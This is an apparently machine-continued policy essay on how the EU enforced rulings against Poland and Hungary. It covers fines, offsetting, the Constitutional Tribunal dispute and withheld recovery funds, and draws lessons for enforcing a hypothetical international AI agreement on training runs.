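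Turów supplies between 5% and 7% of Poland's electricity, enough for about 3 million households, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rejects Poland's appeal against €68.5m fine over coal mine* (2026). Poland generated about 174 terawatt-hours in 2021. If the plant's share was similar then, the daily fine added roughly €15 to €20 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, at a time when Polish wholesale power sold for around €100 or more. The €5 million a day the Czechs had asked for would have exceeded the value of the electricity, but the amount the Vice-President set was low enough for Poland to treat as a running cost.

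The settlement also shows a weakness in letting one injured state bring the case. The fines went to the EU budget, so the Czech government gained nothing by prolonging them and had good reason to take the €45 million. That was a reasonable outcome for a local groundwater dispute. But if one member of an AI agreement sued another over a dangerous training run, the accused could pay the plaintiff to drop the case, and the danger to everyone else would remain.

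### Hungary's asylum rules

Hungary's asylum case went through every stage of the infringement procedure. The Commission sent its formal notice in December 2015 and decided in July 2018 to refer the case to the Court. In December 2020 the Court found that Hungary had restricted access to asylum, unlawfully detained applicants in transit zones on the Serbian border, denied them the right to stay while they appealed, and removed migrants without the safeguards EU law requires.

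Hungary had already closed the transit zones in May 2020, a week after the Court ruled in another case that keeping people in them amounted to detention. At the same time, it introduced a rule that most asylum seekers must first go to a Hungarian embassy in a neighbouring country, usually the one in Belgrade, and declare that they intend to apply. The detention had ended, but the new rule made applying for asylum harder than before. In 2022 Hungary registered fewer than 50 applications.

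The Commission brought its second case in February 2022, and on 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day. The daily sum consists of €900,000 for the asylum procedure and €100,000 for the removals. The judges found that Hungary was "deliberately evading the application of the EU common policy" on asylum, which pushed the work and the cost onto other states. The Commission had asked for far less, proposing a daily penalty of a little over €16,000, or about €6 million a year, according to Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024). The Budapest Times reports that Hungary's justice minister complained that the judges had multiplied the Commission's lump sum by 29 and its daily penalty by 61.

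Orbán's government refused to pay and offered to send migrants to Brussels by bus. It also announced a lawsuit for damages over the judgment. It did not change the asylum rules in the 22 months between the fine and its election defeat.

Magyar's government has not ended the breach either. Brussels Signal's *Hungary's new government breaks with Orbán-era border defence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 its foreign minister, Anita Orbán (no relation to the former prime minister), told parliament that stopping the fine would mean letting people apply for asylum at the border. By July, Magyar was calling the fine "unacceptable" and asking for the money back. *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU* (Zsiros, 2026) reports his argument that nearly every member state now wants tougher border policies, so Hungary should not pay for doing what others do by different means. He also said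 he expected to get the refund because the EU's next long-term budget needs unanimity.

If other states break the same rules, the Commission should sue them too, but that would not make Hungary's breach lawful. The Court has also made a refund unlikely. In January 2026 it held in the Turów case that a judge can lift a daily penalty for the future but cannot cancel what a state already owes. That case concerned an interim penalty, and it would be odd if a penalty for ignoring a final judgment were easier to undo.

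The two sides have sought a settlement that leaves the border fence and most of the policy in place. Two temporary laws, the "state of crisis due to mass migration" and the embassy rule, expire at the end of 2026. The government could let them lapse, but experts doubted this would satisfy the Court, according to Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026). Magyar said in November that he wanted a settlement before the end of the year, according to Bódog's *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter* (2026). On 2 December Márton Hajdu, a member of parliament for Tisza, said the parties were close to a deal. Hungary's 2027 budget contains no money for the fine, according to Kommersant's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026). The penalty was still accruing in early December. After about 900 days, it comes to roughly €1.1 billion, including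 the lump sum but not interest.

### Hungary's law on LGBT content

The case over Hungary's 2021 law on LGBT content (C-769/22) never reached the stage of fines. The Commission sent a formal notice in July 2021, a month after parliament passed the law, and decided to refer the case to the Court of Justice in July 2022. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament joined on the Commission's side, and no state joined on Hungary's. The Commission needs no minimum number of supporters to bring a lawsuit, whereas even a warning under Article 7 needs 21 governments.

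All 27 judges heard the case in November 2024 and gave judgment on 21 April 2026. They found that Hungary had breached the Union's values, listed in Article 2 of the treaty, as well as EU rules on broadcasting and services and several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The states supporting the Commission had disagreed about Article 2. Germany, Belgium and others accepted that the Court could apply it as a rule in its own right, while Spain, the Netherlands and others wanted it used only alongside more specific rules. Hungary argued that the law protected children and did not discriminate.

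On 2 May, days before leaving office, Orbán said his government would not carry out the judgment, when refusing no longer had consequences for him. Budapest police had banned the 2025 Pride march, but they permitted the 2026 march and cited the judgment. Prosecutors dropped charges against the mayor for holding the 2025 march despite the ban. The Commission could still bring a second case over whatever remains of the law after its partial repeal in October, but it would have to start again with a formal notice.

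### Collecting from a state that refuses to pay

Poland and Hungary both refused to pay their fines, and the Commission collected the money anyway. The Commission first sends the state a payment request. If the state misses the deadlines, the Commission deducts the debt and interest from money the EU owes that state, such as development grants. The EU's financial rules allow this deduction, called offsetting, against anyone who owes the Commission money. In September 2024, after Hungary missed the last deadline for its lump sum, the Commission said it would take the €200 million from upcoming payments. A spokesman said it would take time to work out which payments to use, according to ABC News.

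The Commission has collected less than Hungary owes. In a reply published on AsktheEU, a website for requests for EU documents, it said it had billed Hungary €217 million for seven months of daily penalties. By then it had recovered the lump sum and the first three months of penalties, a total of €293 million plus interest. By mid-April 2025 the fines had reached about €512 million, of which the Commission had deducted €357 million, according to Hungarian media cited by Hungarian Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to Orbán, in *EU Commission's Migration Fines on Hungary Exceed €500M*.

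Poland challenged offsetting in the EU's courts and lost every time. Over Turów, it argued that the settlement with Prague had cancelled the fine retroactively. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected this in May 2024, and Poland appealed. Juliane Kokott, an advocate general at the Court of Justice, sided with Poland in July 2025, according to MLex's *Poland should win appeal of fine for Turów lignite mining* (2025). But the Court of Justice upheld the deduction of about €68.5 million in January 2026, as the CJEU's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026) explains. The penalty was meant to make Poland obey the interim order, and the settlement could not change the fact that Poland had disobeyed it for 137 days.

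In the judges' case Poland challenged the deductions for July 2022 to June 2023, about €320 million including interest. It argued that the Constitutional Tribunal had declared the penalty unconstitutional, and that a new Polish law had removed much of the problem nine months before the Court halved the fine. In February 2025 the General Court ruled that neither argument affected the debt, and that the Commission could not reduce the sum by deciding for itself that Poland had partly complied. Once the Court has set a penalty, the Commission must therefore collect all of it and cannot show the kind of leniency that Spain and Portugal received over their deficits in 2016.

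Tusk and Magyar both inherited fines from governments they had campaigned against. Tusk's government brought the Turów appeal, although it had come to office promising to repair relations with the EU, and Magyar wants Hungary's fines refunded.

### Which fines changed anything

Poland paid no fines under the two orders it obeyed, over the forest and the retired judges. Governments give way most readily where they lose least, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make much the same point about the treaties states choose to sign. Poland's compliance therefore does not show that threats work better than fines. Law and Justice lost little by letting the judges return, because it could wait for Supreme Court judges to retire in the ordinary way and fill the vacancies through the National Council it controlled. By 2020 President Duda had appointed a new head of the court.

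Where the stakes were higher, the governments changed the rules just enough to answer the complaint. Poland replaced one disciplinary chamber with a milder one but kept the system for appointing judges that had caused the conflict. Hungary closed its transit zones and moved asylum applications to its embassies. Opposing lawyers then had to show that the replacements were also unlawful, which took more years. An AI agreement would face similar manoeuvres, such as a government splitting one training run between two companies or renaming it.

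The Polish and Hungarian governments treated the fines over Turów and asylum as the price of keeping their policies. Hungary's daily fine comes to €365 million a year, or about 0.18% of national income. Poland's fine of €1 million a day was about 0.06% of its national income. Hungarian voters broadly favoured keeping migrants out, so Orbán could present the fine as the price of defending the border. Magyar's government agrees with Orbán's on little else, but it has also paid to keep the asylum policy. Unlike Orbán's, however, it is seriously negotiating to end the fine. A daily fine can evidently put pressure on a government that wants good relations with the EU, even if it has little effect on one that benefits politically from the dispute.

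It is unclear whether higher fines would have worked. The treaty sets no ceiling on penalties in second cases, and in 2024 the judges imposed far more than the Commission had proposed. But offsetting cannot recover more than the EU owes the state, and politicians who lose little personally from a fine may put up with a very large one. The European Policy Centre's *Closing the compliance gap in migration and asylum after Hungary's elections* doubts that the Commission would even sue over the EU's new asylum rules while many states are unready to apply them.

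### Whether courts are too slow

Critics of the infringement procedure often say that courts are too slow to stop a government determined to entrench itself. The table shows how many months each case took. The count for Turów starts in September 2020, when the Czech complaint to the Commission took the place of a formal notice.

| Case | Formal notice to referral | Referral to first order or judgment | Referral to first fine | Referral to end |
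|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, disciplining judges | 11 | 3 (interim order) | 7 | 26 |
| Poland, Turów mine | 5 | 3 (interim order) | 7 | 11 (settlement) |
| Hungary, asylum | 31 | 29 | 71 | open after 100 |
| Hungary, LGBT content | 12 | 45 | none | 45 |

The criticism is fair for the two Hungarian cases, in which the Commission did not ask for an interim order. It also spent 31 months exchanging letters over asylum before it went to the Court, and waited another 14 months after winning the first judgment to bring the second case. In the Polish cases, the Commission and the Czech Republic did ask, and they got binding orders within about three months, including one after a week in the Białowieża case and one after 17 days in the retired judges case. A court can therefore act in the time a large training run takes, if someone asks it to and the rules permit an order before the final judgment.

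The court acted quickly, but for more than eight months Poland ignored its order to stop mining at Turów. An AI agreement might one day need a similar order, telling a state to halt an expensive industrial operation on its own soil until a court has decided whether it is lawful. If a state stops mining late, the remaining coal stays in the ground, but a finished AI model continues to exist and is easy to copy. A fine that accumulates slowly would therefore protect the other members even less under an AI agreement.

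The EU could at least make Poland and Hungary pay, because it could deduct the fines from the money it sends every member each year, even those that pay in more than they receive. The members of an AI agreement without a common budget would have to decide in advance what they could take from an offender without its consent. They could require each state to deposit money when it joins, or make its supply of chips or access to shared computing depend on its compliance. The deposit would have to be large to matter to a government that expects great wealth or military advantage from its models, and such a government is unlikely to agree to a large deposit.

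## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal against the primacy of EU law

Poland's government had a legal excuse for ignoring the orders that led to its fines. In 2021 the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the EU Court's interim orders on the Polish judiciary did not apply in Poland. Later that year it ruled that parts of the EU treaties, as the EU Court read them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. After that, Polish judges could not follow the EU Court on these points without defying the Tribunal.

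### Primacy and the judges who apply it

The principle that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, constitutions included, comes from a dispute over an electricity bill. Italy nationalised its power industry in 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the affected companies, refused to pay an invoice from the new state utility, ENEL. He argued that the nationalisation breached the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. A small-claims judge in Milan asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the treaty. The Italian government objected that an Italian judge simply had to apply the Italian law.

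In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice distinguished the EEC Treaty from ordinary international treaties. It reasoned that the treaty had created its own legal system, which became part of each member state's law and which national courts had to apply. The states had permanently given up some of their sovereign rights to create this system, and each had accepted it on condition that the others did too, so no state could let a later law of its own override it. Costa himself gained little, since two of the four articles he relied on gave individuals no rights.

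In 1970 the Court ruled that EU law has primacy even over national constitutions. In 1978 it required every national judge, however junior, to set aside a conflicting national law without waiting for a constitutional court. The treaties still do not state the principle, as *Costa and the primacy of Union law*, a chapter on the case, points out. Governments wrote it into a European constitution that French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005, then settled for a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty that recalls the Court's case law.

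Primacy depends on national judges because the EU Court of Justice cannot apply it alone. When a national judge refers a question, the Court interprets EU law, but it cannot strike down the national law or decide the case. Most enforcement of EU law therefore falls to ordinary judges in 27 countries, and a government can weaken it by punishing them. In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, relied on a new ruling from the Court to ask who had backed the candidates for Poland's politicised National Council of the Judiciary. The Supreme Court's disciplinary chamber suspended him in February 2020, and he did not return to work for more than two years.

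### How Law and Justice filled the Tribunal

The lower house of parliament elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for nine-year terms. In its last weeks in power in 2015, the majority led by Civic Platform, Tusk's party, elected five judges to seats that would fall vacant in November and December. Law and Justice won the election, refused to recognise any of the five and elected five others, whom President Duda swore in (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*). That December the Tribunal, where previously elected judges still had a majority, ruled that the outgoing parliament had validly filled three of the seats but not the other two. Both parties had overreached, but only Law and Justice ignored the ruling. Poles call the three judges it elected to the validly filled seats "understudies".

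In December 2016 Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska president of the Tribunal on the votes of six of its 15 judges, although the constitution requires candidates to have the support of a majority of the judges. The judges had met to nominate candidates on the same day they received the summons. One was absent, and eight of the 14 present refused to vote and asked for a postponement. By October 2021 Law and Justice's parliamentary majority had elected every judge on the bench.

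### The two judgments of 2021

The first case, P 7/20, came from the disciplinary chamber after the EU Court issued an order against it in April 2020. Małgorzata Bednarek, a member of the chamber, was handling the case of a judge accused of a traffic offence, and the chamber asked the Tribunal whether such orders bound Poland. Stanisław Piotrowicz, a former Law and Justice member of parliament, presided over the Tribunal's panel, according to Rule of Law in Poland's *Constitutional Tribunal ruled*.

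On 14 July 2021 the panel ruled by majority that the EU Court of Justice's interim orders did not apply. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal's *The obligation of an EU Member State to implement interim measures* (2021) sets out the reasoning. The judges accepted that a state must normally carry out the Court's interim orders, but only within the powers that the states have conferred on the EU. They held that Poland had never given the EU power over the organisation of its courts, that the Polish constitution did not allow it to do so, and that the Court had therefore acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. They ruled that Polish authorities could not apply EU law to this extent, but did not claim to annul any of it. In practice, this gave the government what it needed. The European Commission replied that the Court's orders bind every national authority and court.

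Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki brought the second case, K 3/21. In March 2021 the EU Court had ruled that Polish courts must be able to review whether the National Council's choices for the Supreme Court were lawful, and Morawiecki asked the Tribunal to review the treaty articles on which that ruling was based. On 7 October the Tribunal held, by 12 votes to 2, that Articles 1 and 19 of the Treaty on European Union, as the Court interpreted them, were incompatible with the constitution. Article 19 obliges states to provide effective legal protection wherever EU law applies, and Polish judges had been using it to question irregular appointments.

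Rule of Law in Poland's *Legal PolExit* argues that Morawiecki wanted to stop judges from citing the Court and to gain an argument in negotiations with the Commission. Paweł Jabłoński, a deputy foreign minister, insisted that the ruling did not conflict with the membership treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court rules Poland's Constitution has primacy over European Union laws* (2021). The government maintained that the Tribunal had rejected only the meaning the Court had read into the treaties. But if a state's own judges decide which of a treaty court's interpretations count, the treaty has little force against that state.

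The Tribunal soon applied the same reasoning to a treaty outside EU law, the European Convention on Human Rights. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, found that a Tribunal panel that included an understudy was not a lawful court. In March 2022 the Tribunal rejected the Strasbourg court's reading of the right to a fair trial, along with four of its judgments against Poland. Three of those judgments concerned irregularly appointed judges, and one concerned the early dismissal of two court vice-presidents.

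### The Court's answer

The Commission opened an infringement procedure in December 2021 and sued in 2023. The Court ruled on the case, C-448/23, on 18 December 2025, more than four years after K 3/21. By then, Tusk's government had dropped Poland's defence, according to *What goes around comes around*, a legal commentary in Diritti Comparati.

The Commission won on every point. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), the judges found that the Tribunal had breached the primacy of EU law and the binding effect of the Court's decisions. It had also denied Poles effective legal protection by barring national courts from reviewing the appointment of judges. Poland could not use its constitutional identity to justify departing from values it had freely accepted when it joined. A national court that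 suspects the EU of exceeding its powers may ask the Court of Justice, but may not decide the question itself.

The judges also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court established by law, because the appointments of the three understudies in 2015 and of Przyłębska in 2016 had broken fundamental Polish rules. The Tribunal dismissed the ruling, saying it rested on the false premise that European law has primacy over Polish law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (2025).

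Any fines for ignoring the ruling would fall on a government that agrees with the Court but could not reform the Tribunal by ordinary legislation without the president's support.

### Germany's ruling and the case for the Tribunal

The Tribunal had a stronger argument than its membership might suggest. The EU has only the powers its members confer on it, and no treaty article gives it the power to organise national courts. Article 8 of the Polish constitution makes it the country's supreme law, and Article 188 lets the Tribunal review treaties against it, as Dąbrowski (2023) explains. The EU's own judges invented primacy, and if they alone decide how far the EU's powers extend, the states have no independent check on an institution that may be enlarging its own authority. Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) makes this complaint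 about Case C-448/23.

In 2005, long before Law and Justice filled the Tribunal with its appointees, the judges reviewing Poland's accession to the EU had already reserved the right to check whether EU bodies stayed within their delegated powers. In its 2010 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the Tribunal again described itself as "the court of the last word" on the constitution. In P 7/20 the judges cited courts in Germany, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Spain, Romania and Italy that claimed a similar power of review.

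The Polish judges' best precedent was a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on 5 May 2020. It concerned a programme under which the European Central Bank (ECB) had bought government bonds since 2015. The Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges called that approval incomprehensible, and so beyond the Court of Justice's powers, because that court had barely examined whether the economic side effects were proportionate. They told the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part unless the ECB justified the programme within three months. The Polish judges borrowed the German test, which is met only if an EU body exceeds its powers manifestly and in a way that shifts the balance of power between the EU and its members.

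One reply to the Tribunal is that a state may organise its courts as it likes but still owes its partners independent judges, just as it may set its own income tax but may not tax other EU citizens more heavily because of their nationality. Poland accepted that obligation under Article 19 of the treaty, and *Costa* had established the primacy of EU law 40 years before Poland joined. The Tribunal's defenders can fairly answer that the Court only began using Article 19 to protect judges' independence in 2018. But the states created the Court to settle disputes over how far an obligation extends.

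Poland's own case law also counts against K 3/21. In the 2005 accession judgment, the Tribunal said that Poland could respond to an irreconcilable conflict between its constitution and EU law by amending the constitution, seeking a change in EU law or leaving the EU. That year it also found the law on the European arrest warrant unconstitutional because it allowed the extradition of Polish citizens. The Tribunal gave parliament 18 months to act, and Poland amended the constitution in 2006. After K 3/21, Morawiecki's government took none of the three steps. Ziółkowski (2024), in *Heavy clouds, no rain*, argues that the Tribunal reused older judgments that were sceptical of primacy but gave no strong grounds for ruling against the treaties, and that it misused foreign comparisons.

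The German dispute ended in about 18 months. The ECB gave the Bundesbank documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the Bundesbank continued to buy bonds. In 2021 the German court refused to order anything more. The Commission opened an infringement procedure that June and closed it in December, after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to use every means available to avoid another such ruling.

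The German government's promise carries limited weight because the government cannot tell judges what to decide. The Federal Constitutional Court has not given up its power of review, although in December 2022 it rejected a challenge to the EU's recovery fund. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, describes the principle that neither constitutional identity nor review of EU powers can override primacy, whoever sits on the national court. The German ruling of 2020 therefore violates this principle, as the Polish rulings do.

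The two disputes otherwise differed a great deal. The German complainants were private citizens suing over a single ECB programme, and the judges referred their question to the Court of Justice before ruling. The Polish cases were brought by a prime minister and by a court chamber that was subject to an EU order, and they covered a whole class of judgments, including future ones. Germany's constitutional judges are elected by a two-thirds majority in one of the two houses of parliament, so one party usually cannot choose them alone. The ECB could satisfy the German court by giving better reasons for its programme, but the Court of Justice could have satisfied the Polish Tribunal only by no longer ruling on the subject.

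### Repair after 2023

Tusk's coalition took office with a majority in parliament but without the three-fifths it needs to override a presidential veto. The Commission released the money it had withheld from Poland within months. In 2024 parliament passed bills to let judges choose most members of the National Council again and to rebuild the Tribunal. President Duda sent the bills to the Tribunal for review instead of signing or vetoing them, so its disputed judges were left to rule on the bill that would replace them. The bills did not take effect. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, succeeded Duda in August 2025 and has resisted the government just as firmly.

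The government fell back on refusing to cooperate with the Tribunal. A judgment takes effect when the government publishes it in the official journal, and Tusk's ministers stopped publishing judgments because they believed the unlawful appointments had compromised the whole bench. Law and Justice had done the same in 2016, when it refused to publish a judgment against its own law on the Tribunal. The government now still applies laws that the Tribunal considers void. Parliament also cut the Tribunal's budget, and Polskie Radio reported after the C-448/23 ruling that the Tribunal's judges had gone unpaid for months.

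In the ordinary courts, more than 2,500 judges, about a quarter of the total, were appointed through the National Council that Law and Justice remade. Dismissing them all at once would leave the courts short of judges and cast doubt on every judgment they have given. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned Poland in 2024 against cancelling the appointments by statute without assessing them individually. Assessing that many judges individually would take years and require a law that the president will sign.

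In 2026 the government tried to regain control of the Tribunal by filling its seats. Parliament began electing new judges in March and had elected eight by September. President Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, including Maciej Berek, a former minister close to Tusk, so they took their oaths in parliament. The government's lawyers argue that the president's role in the oath is purely ceremonial. Law and Justice replies that judges must take the oath before him, and that the five gave up their seats by not doing so.

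On 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she was suspending the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy for a month and taking charge herself. Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to Law and Justice, had succeeded Przyłębska in 2024. His supporters cut through the fence with a power tool, and police stopped him from entering the grounds, according to Notes From Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026). Nawrocki turned his plane back from a state visit to Senegal and arrived in the early hours, and the argument at the entrance led to pushing and shoving, according to Xinhua's *How Poland's Constitutional Tribunal row affects its politics?* (2026).

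Korwin-Piotrowska then convened an assembly of the judges. By law it needs two-thirds of them, or ten of the 15, but only eight came. Her side excluded the two suspended men and the last remaining understudy from the count, which reduced the total to 12 and made eight two-thirds. On 18 November the assembly lifted the immunity of Święczkowski and his deputy but refused to let prosecutors arrest Święczkowski, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Już wszystko wiadomo. Zgromadzenie Ogólne TK zdecydowało o losie Święczkowskiego* (2026). He could face charges that include exceeding his authority, according to The Straits Times' *Polish Constitutional Tribunal judges strip immunity from contested tribunal president* (2026). By early December Korwin-Piotrowska had called another assembly on his immunity, according to Super Express' *Klamka zapadła w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego*.

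The government calls this "transitional justice", painful but necessary after Law and Justice's capture of the Tribunal, and cites the European rulings in its support. Those rulings establish that the old appointments were unlawful, but not that a judge can take office without the president or that one judge can suspend another. Mateusz Radajewski, a constitutional lawyer, argues in Rzeczpospolita's *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026) that Polish law has no such procedure and that Święczkowski is still president. The EU Court faulted Przyłębska's appointment partly because the judges met without a full bench. The next Law and Justice government will be able to make a similar complaint about the meetings of November 2026.

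### Treaties without primacy

Most treaties do not require national courts to give them precedence over domestic law, as the Court held in *Costa* that EU law does. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules for treaties, forbids a state to use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. The only exception, in Article 46, lets a state escape a treaty if it joined in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule on who can conclude treaties. But Article 27 governs the state's liability towards other states, not what its judges must do, and in many countries a judge can apply a treaty only after parliament has turned it into a statute.

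*Medellín v. Texas*, a 2008 judgment of the US Supreme Court, shows how an international ruling can bind a country without being enforceable in its own courts. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, and the police had not told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held by six votes to three that American courts could not enforce it without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Congress did not act, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Mexico could have asked the UN Security Council to enforce the ruling, but the United States has a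 veto there.

The outcome in *Medellín* did not depend on disloyal or irregularly appointed judges. A treaty can fail in the same way even where courts work properly, so this is the more likely problem for an AI agreement. A government might agree to a compute threshold in good faith, and a developer might then persuade a court that no statute allows officials to stop its training run or let foreign inspectors into its data centre.

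The usual answer is to require each state to pass the necessary laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention does so, and the United States passed its statute in 1998. But the statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. A state could add a similar exception to its law implementing an AI agreement, and the other members would then have to rely on obligations that its courts cannot suspend.

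Licences for large training runs, search powers for inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and fines on developers all depend on the offending state's own courts. The other members can carry out some measures themselves, such as withholding chips, keeping a deposit or closing their cloud services and markets to the offender's companies. Sensors in data centres are an intermediate case, since a government can remove them but cannot easily hide that it has. Most of the measures that still work when the offender's courts are hostile punish a breach after it has happened, and they work best against a state that depends on foreign chips. If a state makes its own chips, the members would need to know before they sign which obligations, if any, they could still enforce from outside.

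## Poland's withheld funds, 2021 to 2024

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal could tell Polish judges to disregard the EU's Court of Justice, but it had no power to make the Commission release money. By the end of 2023, Poland could not access about €137 billion in EU funds, nearly 250 times the €557 million in fines it had run up over its disciplinary chamber. A quarter of the €137 billion was loans that Poland would have had to repay, but the withheld funds still put far more financial pressure on Poland than the fines did. On a single day in February 2024, eleven weeks after a new government took office, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive all the withheld money.

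### Two ways of withholding money

In 2020 the EU agreed to borrow up to €750 billion to help its members recover from the pandemic, and it distributes most of that money through the Recovery and Resilience Facility. Each state has a maximum allocation and drafts a plan of reforms and investments. The Commission assesses the plan and agrees with the government on milestones, which are reforms or targets that the state must meet before it gets a payment. The Council then approves the plan. When the state has met a batch of milestones, it sends the Commission a payment request with evidence. The Commission assesses the request, a committee of national officials gives an opinion on that assessment, and the Commission pays. It cannot pay if the state has since reversed an earlier milestone.

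The EU pays out cohesion money, which funds things like roads, training and clean energy in poorer regions, by reimbursing states for projects they have already paid for. In the 2021 to 2027 budget, cohesion money and several smaller funds come with "enabling conditions". Sixteen of these apply to particular sectors and four apply to all spending. One of the four is respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees everyone access to an independent court, so a lack of judicial independence in Poland could hold up money for a Polish road. While a state fails a condition, the Commission reimburses only technical assistance and projects that would help the state meet it.

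Under Article 7, a state keeps its vote until the other states agree to suspend it. When funding is conditional, the state gets no money until the Commission is satisfied, so delay hurts the state, and its allies in the Council have no sanction to veto. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim?*, a 2026 article in the journal European Papers, points out that the Commission can in effect withhold cohesion money by itself. The EU has a third instrument, the Conditionality Regulation, but has used it only against Hungary.

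### The price of a recovery plan

Poland submitted its recovery plan on 3 May 2021. The Commission normally has two months to assess a plan, but it took almost 13 to assess Poland's while the two sides argued about the disciplinary chamber. The Commission approved the €35.4 billion plan on 1 June 2022 (Euronews, 2022), and the Council approved it on 17 June.

Poland's concessions on its courts were only part of the reason the Commission settled. According to Politico, the Commission had an extra reason to agree because France wanted a deal on a minimum corporate tax that Poland was blocking. Russia had also invaded Ukraine, and Poland needed both its partners and the money. Two commissioners voted against the plan, and three more sent letters of concern.

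Two of the milestones concerned judges. Poland had to replace the disciplinary chamber with an independent one and stop punishing judges for their rulings, for referring questions to the EU Court or for checking whether a colleague's appointment was lawful. It also had to give new hearings to the judges whom the old chamber had punished. A third milestone required it to use Arachne, an anti-fraud database. People in Brussels called all three the "super milestones" because Poland could receive no regular payment until it had met them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision on the approval of the assessment* (2022) says that Poland should meet them before submitting its first payment request, and that the assessment should be based on the law in force on the date of that request.

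Critics thought the Commission had asked too little of Poland in return for approving the plan. The milestones did not oblige Poland to carry out everything the EU Court had ordered on judicial independence, and they did not require changes to the politicised National Council of the Judiciary. An article on Verfassungsblog (2022), a site for constitutional lawyers, argued that the bill meant to satisfy the milestones did so only in appearance. The Commission had also approved the plan before Poland's parliament had finished with that bill. On 9 June the European Parliament voted 411 to 129 to criticise the approval, according to IEU Monitoring (2022). Four European associations of judges sued to annul the Council's decision, but the General Court ruled that they had no standing, and they appealed.

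The Commission answered that the plan was in addition to its other measures. It told Parliament on 7 June that the lawsuits and the daily penalty would continue, and that the milestones were a "safety net" for them, according to the debate record (European Parliament, 2022). It also promised no further payments unless Poland showed by the end of 2023 that all the unlawfully dismissed judges were back at work.

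### What Law and Justice changed

The new law, the Act of 9 June 2022, abolished the disciplinary chamber. Judges in the old chamber had earned 40% more than their colleagues and controlled their own budget. Judges in the chamber that replaced it had neither privilege. The Act also barred disciplining judges for the content of their decisions or for referring questions to the EU Court, and it created a procedure for testing whether a judge was independent.

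But the Act kept a rule that nobody could challenge a Supreme Court judge solely because of how the judge was appointed. It also left in place the disciplinary offences that parliament had created in December 2019, and it did not change the National Council. Suspended judges did not return automatically but had to ask for a review within six months.

That autumn Poland told the Commission that it did not meet the Charter condition, which blocked €76.5 billion of cohesion and other money. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site, reported that Poland received only small advances and technical assistance, and that a Commission spokesman warned it might have to repay the advances if it still did not meet the condition at the end of the year.

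In early 2023 the government tried again. Parliament passed a bill to move judges' disciplinary cases to the Supreme Administrative Court and to widen the test of judges' independence. President Duda, an ally of the government, sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. For most of the year the Tribunal could not assemble enough judges to hear the case, because several judges denied that Julia Przyłębska was still its president. It struck the bill down on 11 December 2023, the day parliament elected Donald Tusk prime minister.

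Law and Justice therefore never submitted a payment request, and the Commission never had to rule formally on whether the government had met the milestones. The judicial milestones were still unmet in November 2023 (Euronews, 2023). Poland nevertheless received €5.1 billion in December, because the rules exempted advances for energy projects from the milestones. The Commission had backed that advance, along with a plan worth €59.8 billion, while Law and Justice ministers were still in office.

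The government could hold out so long partly because the freeze took time to hurt. Poland could keep spending cohesion money from the previous EU budget until the end of 2023, and a state development fund lent money to start recovery projects. Most of the money Law and Justice stood to lose would have arrived after the next election. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the government gained immediately from controlling the courts, while the punishment was several periods away.

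### Eleven weeks

Tusk campaigned on restoring Poland's compliance with EU law and getting the money released. Law and Justice lost its majority on 15 October 2023. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim?* describes the frozen money as arguably one of the decisive factors. That is possible, but voters were also angry about prices and abortion, and nobody can say how many voted differently because of the frozen funds.

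Tusk's government took office on 13 December and submitted Poland's first payment request, for €6.3 billion, two days later. On 17 January the government notified the Commission that it now met the Charter condition. The justice minister, Adam Bodnar, issued an order on disciplinary cases on 15 February and presented his action plan to the other governments on 20 February. On 23 February the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in Warsaw that the Commission would release the funds. She based the decision on the reforms Poland had launched and on "immediate measures" for judicial independence, according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming release of European funds for Poland* (2024).

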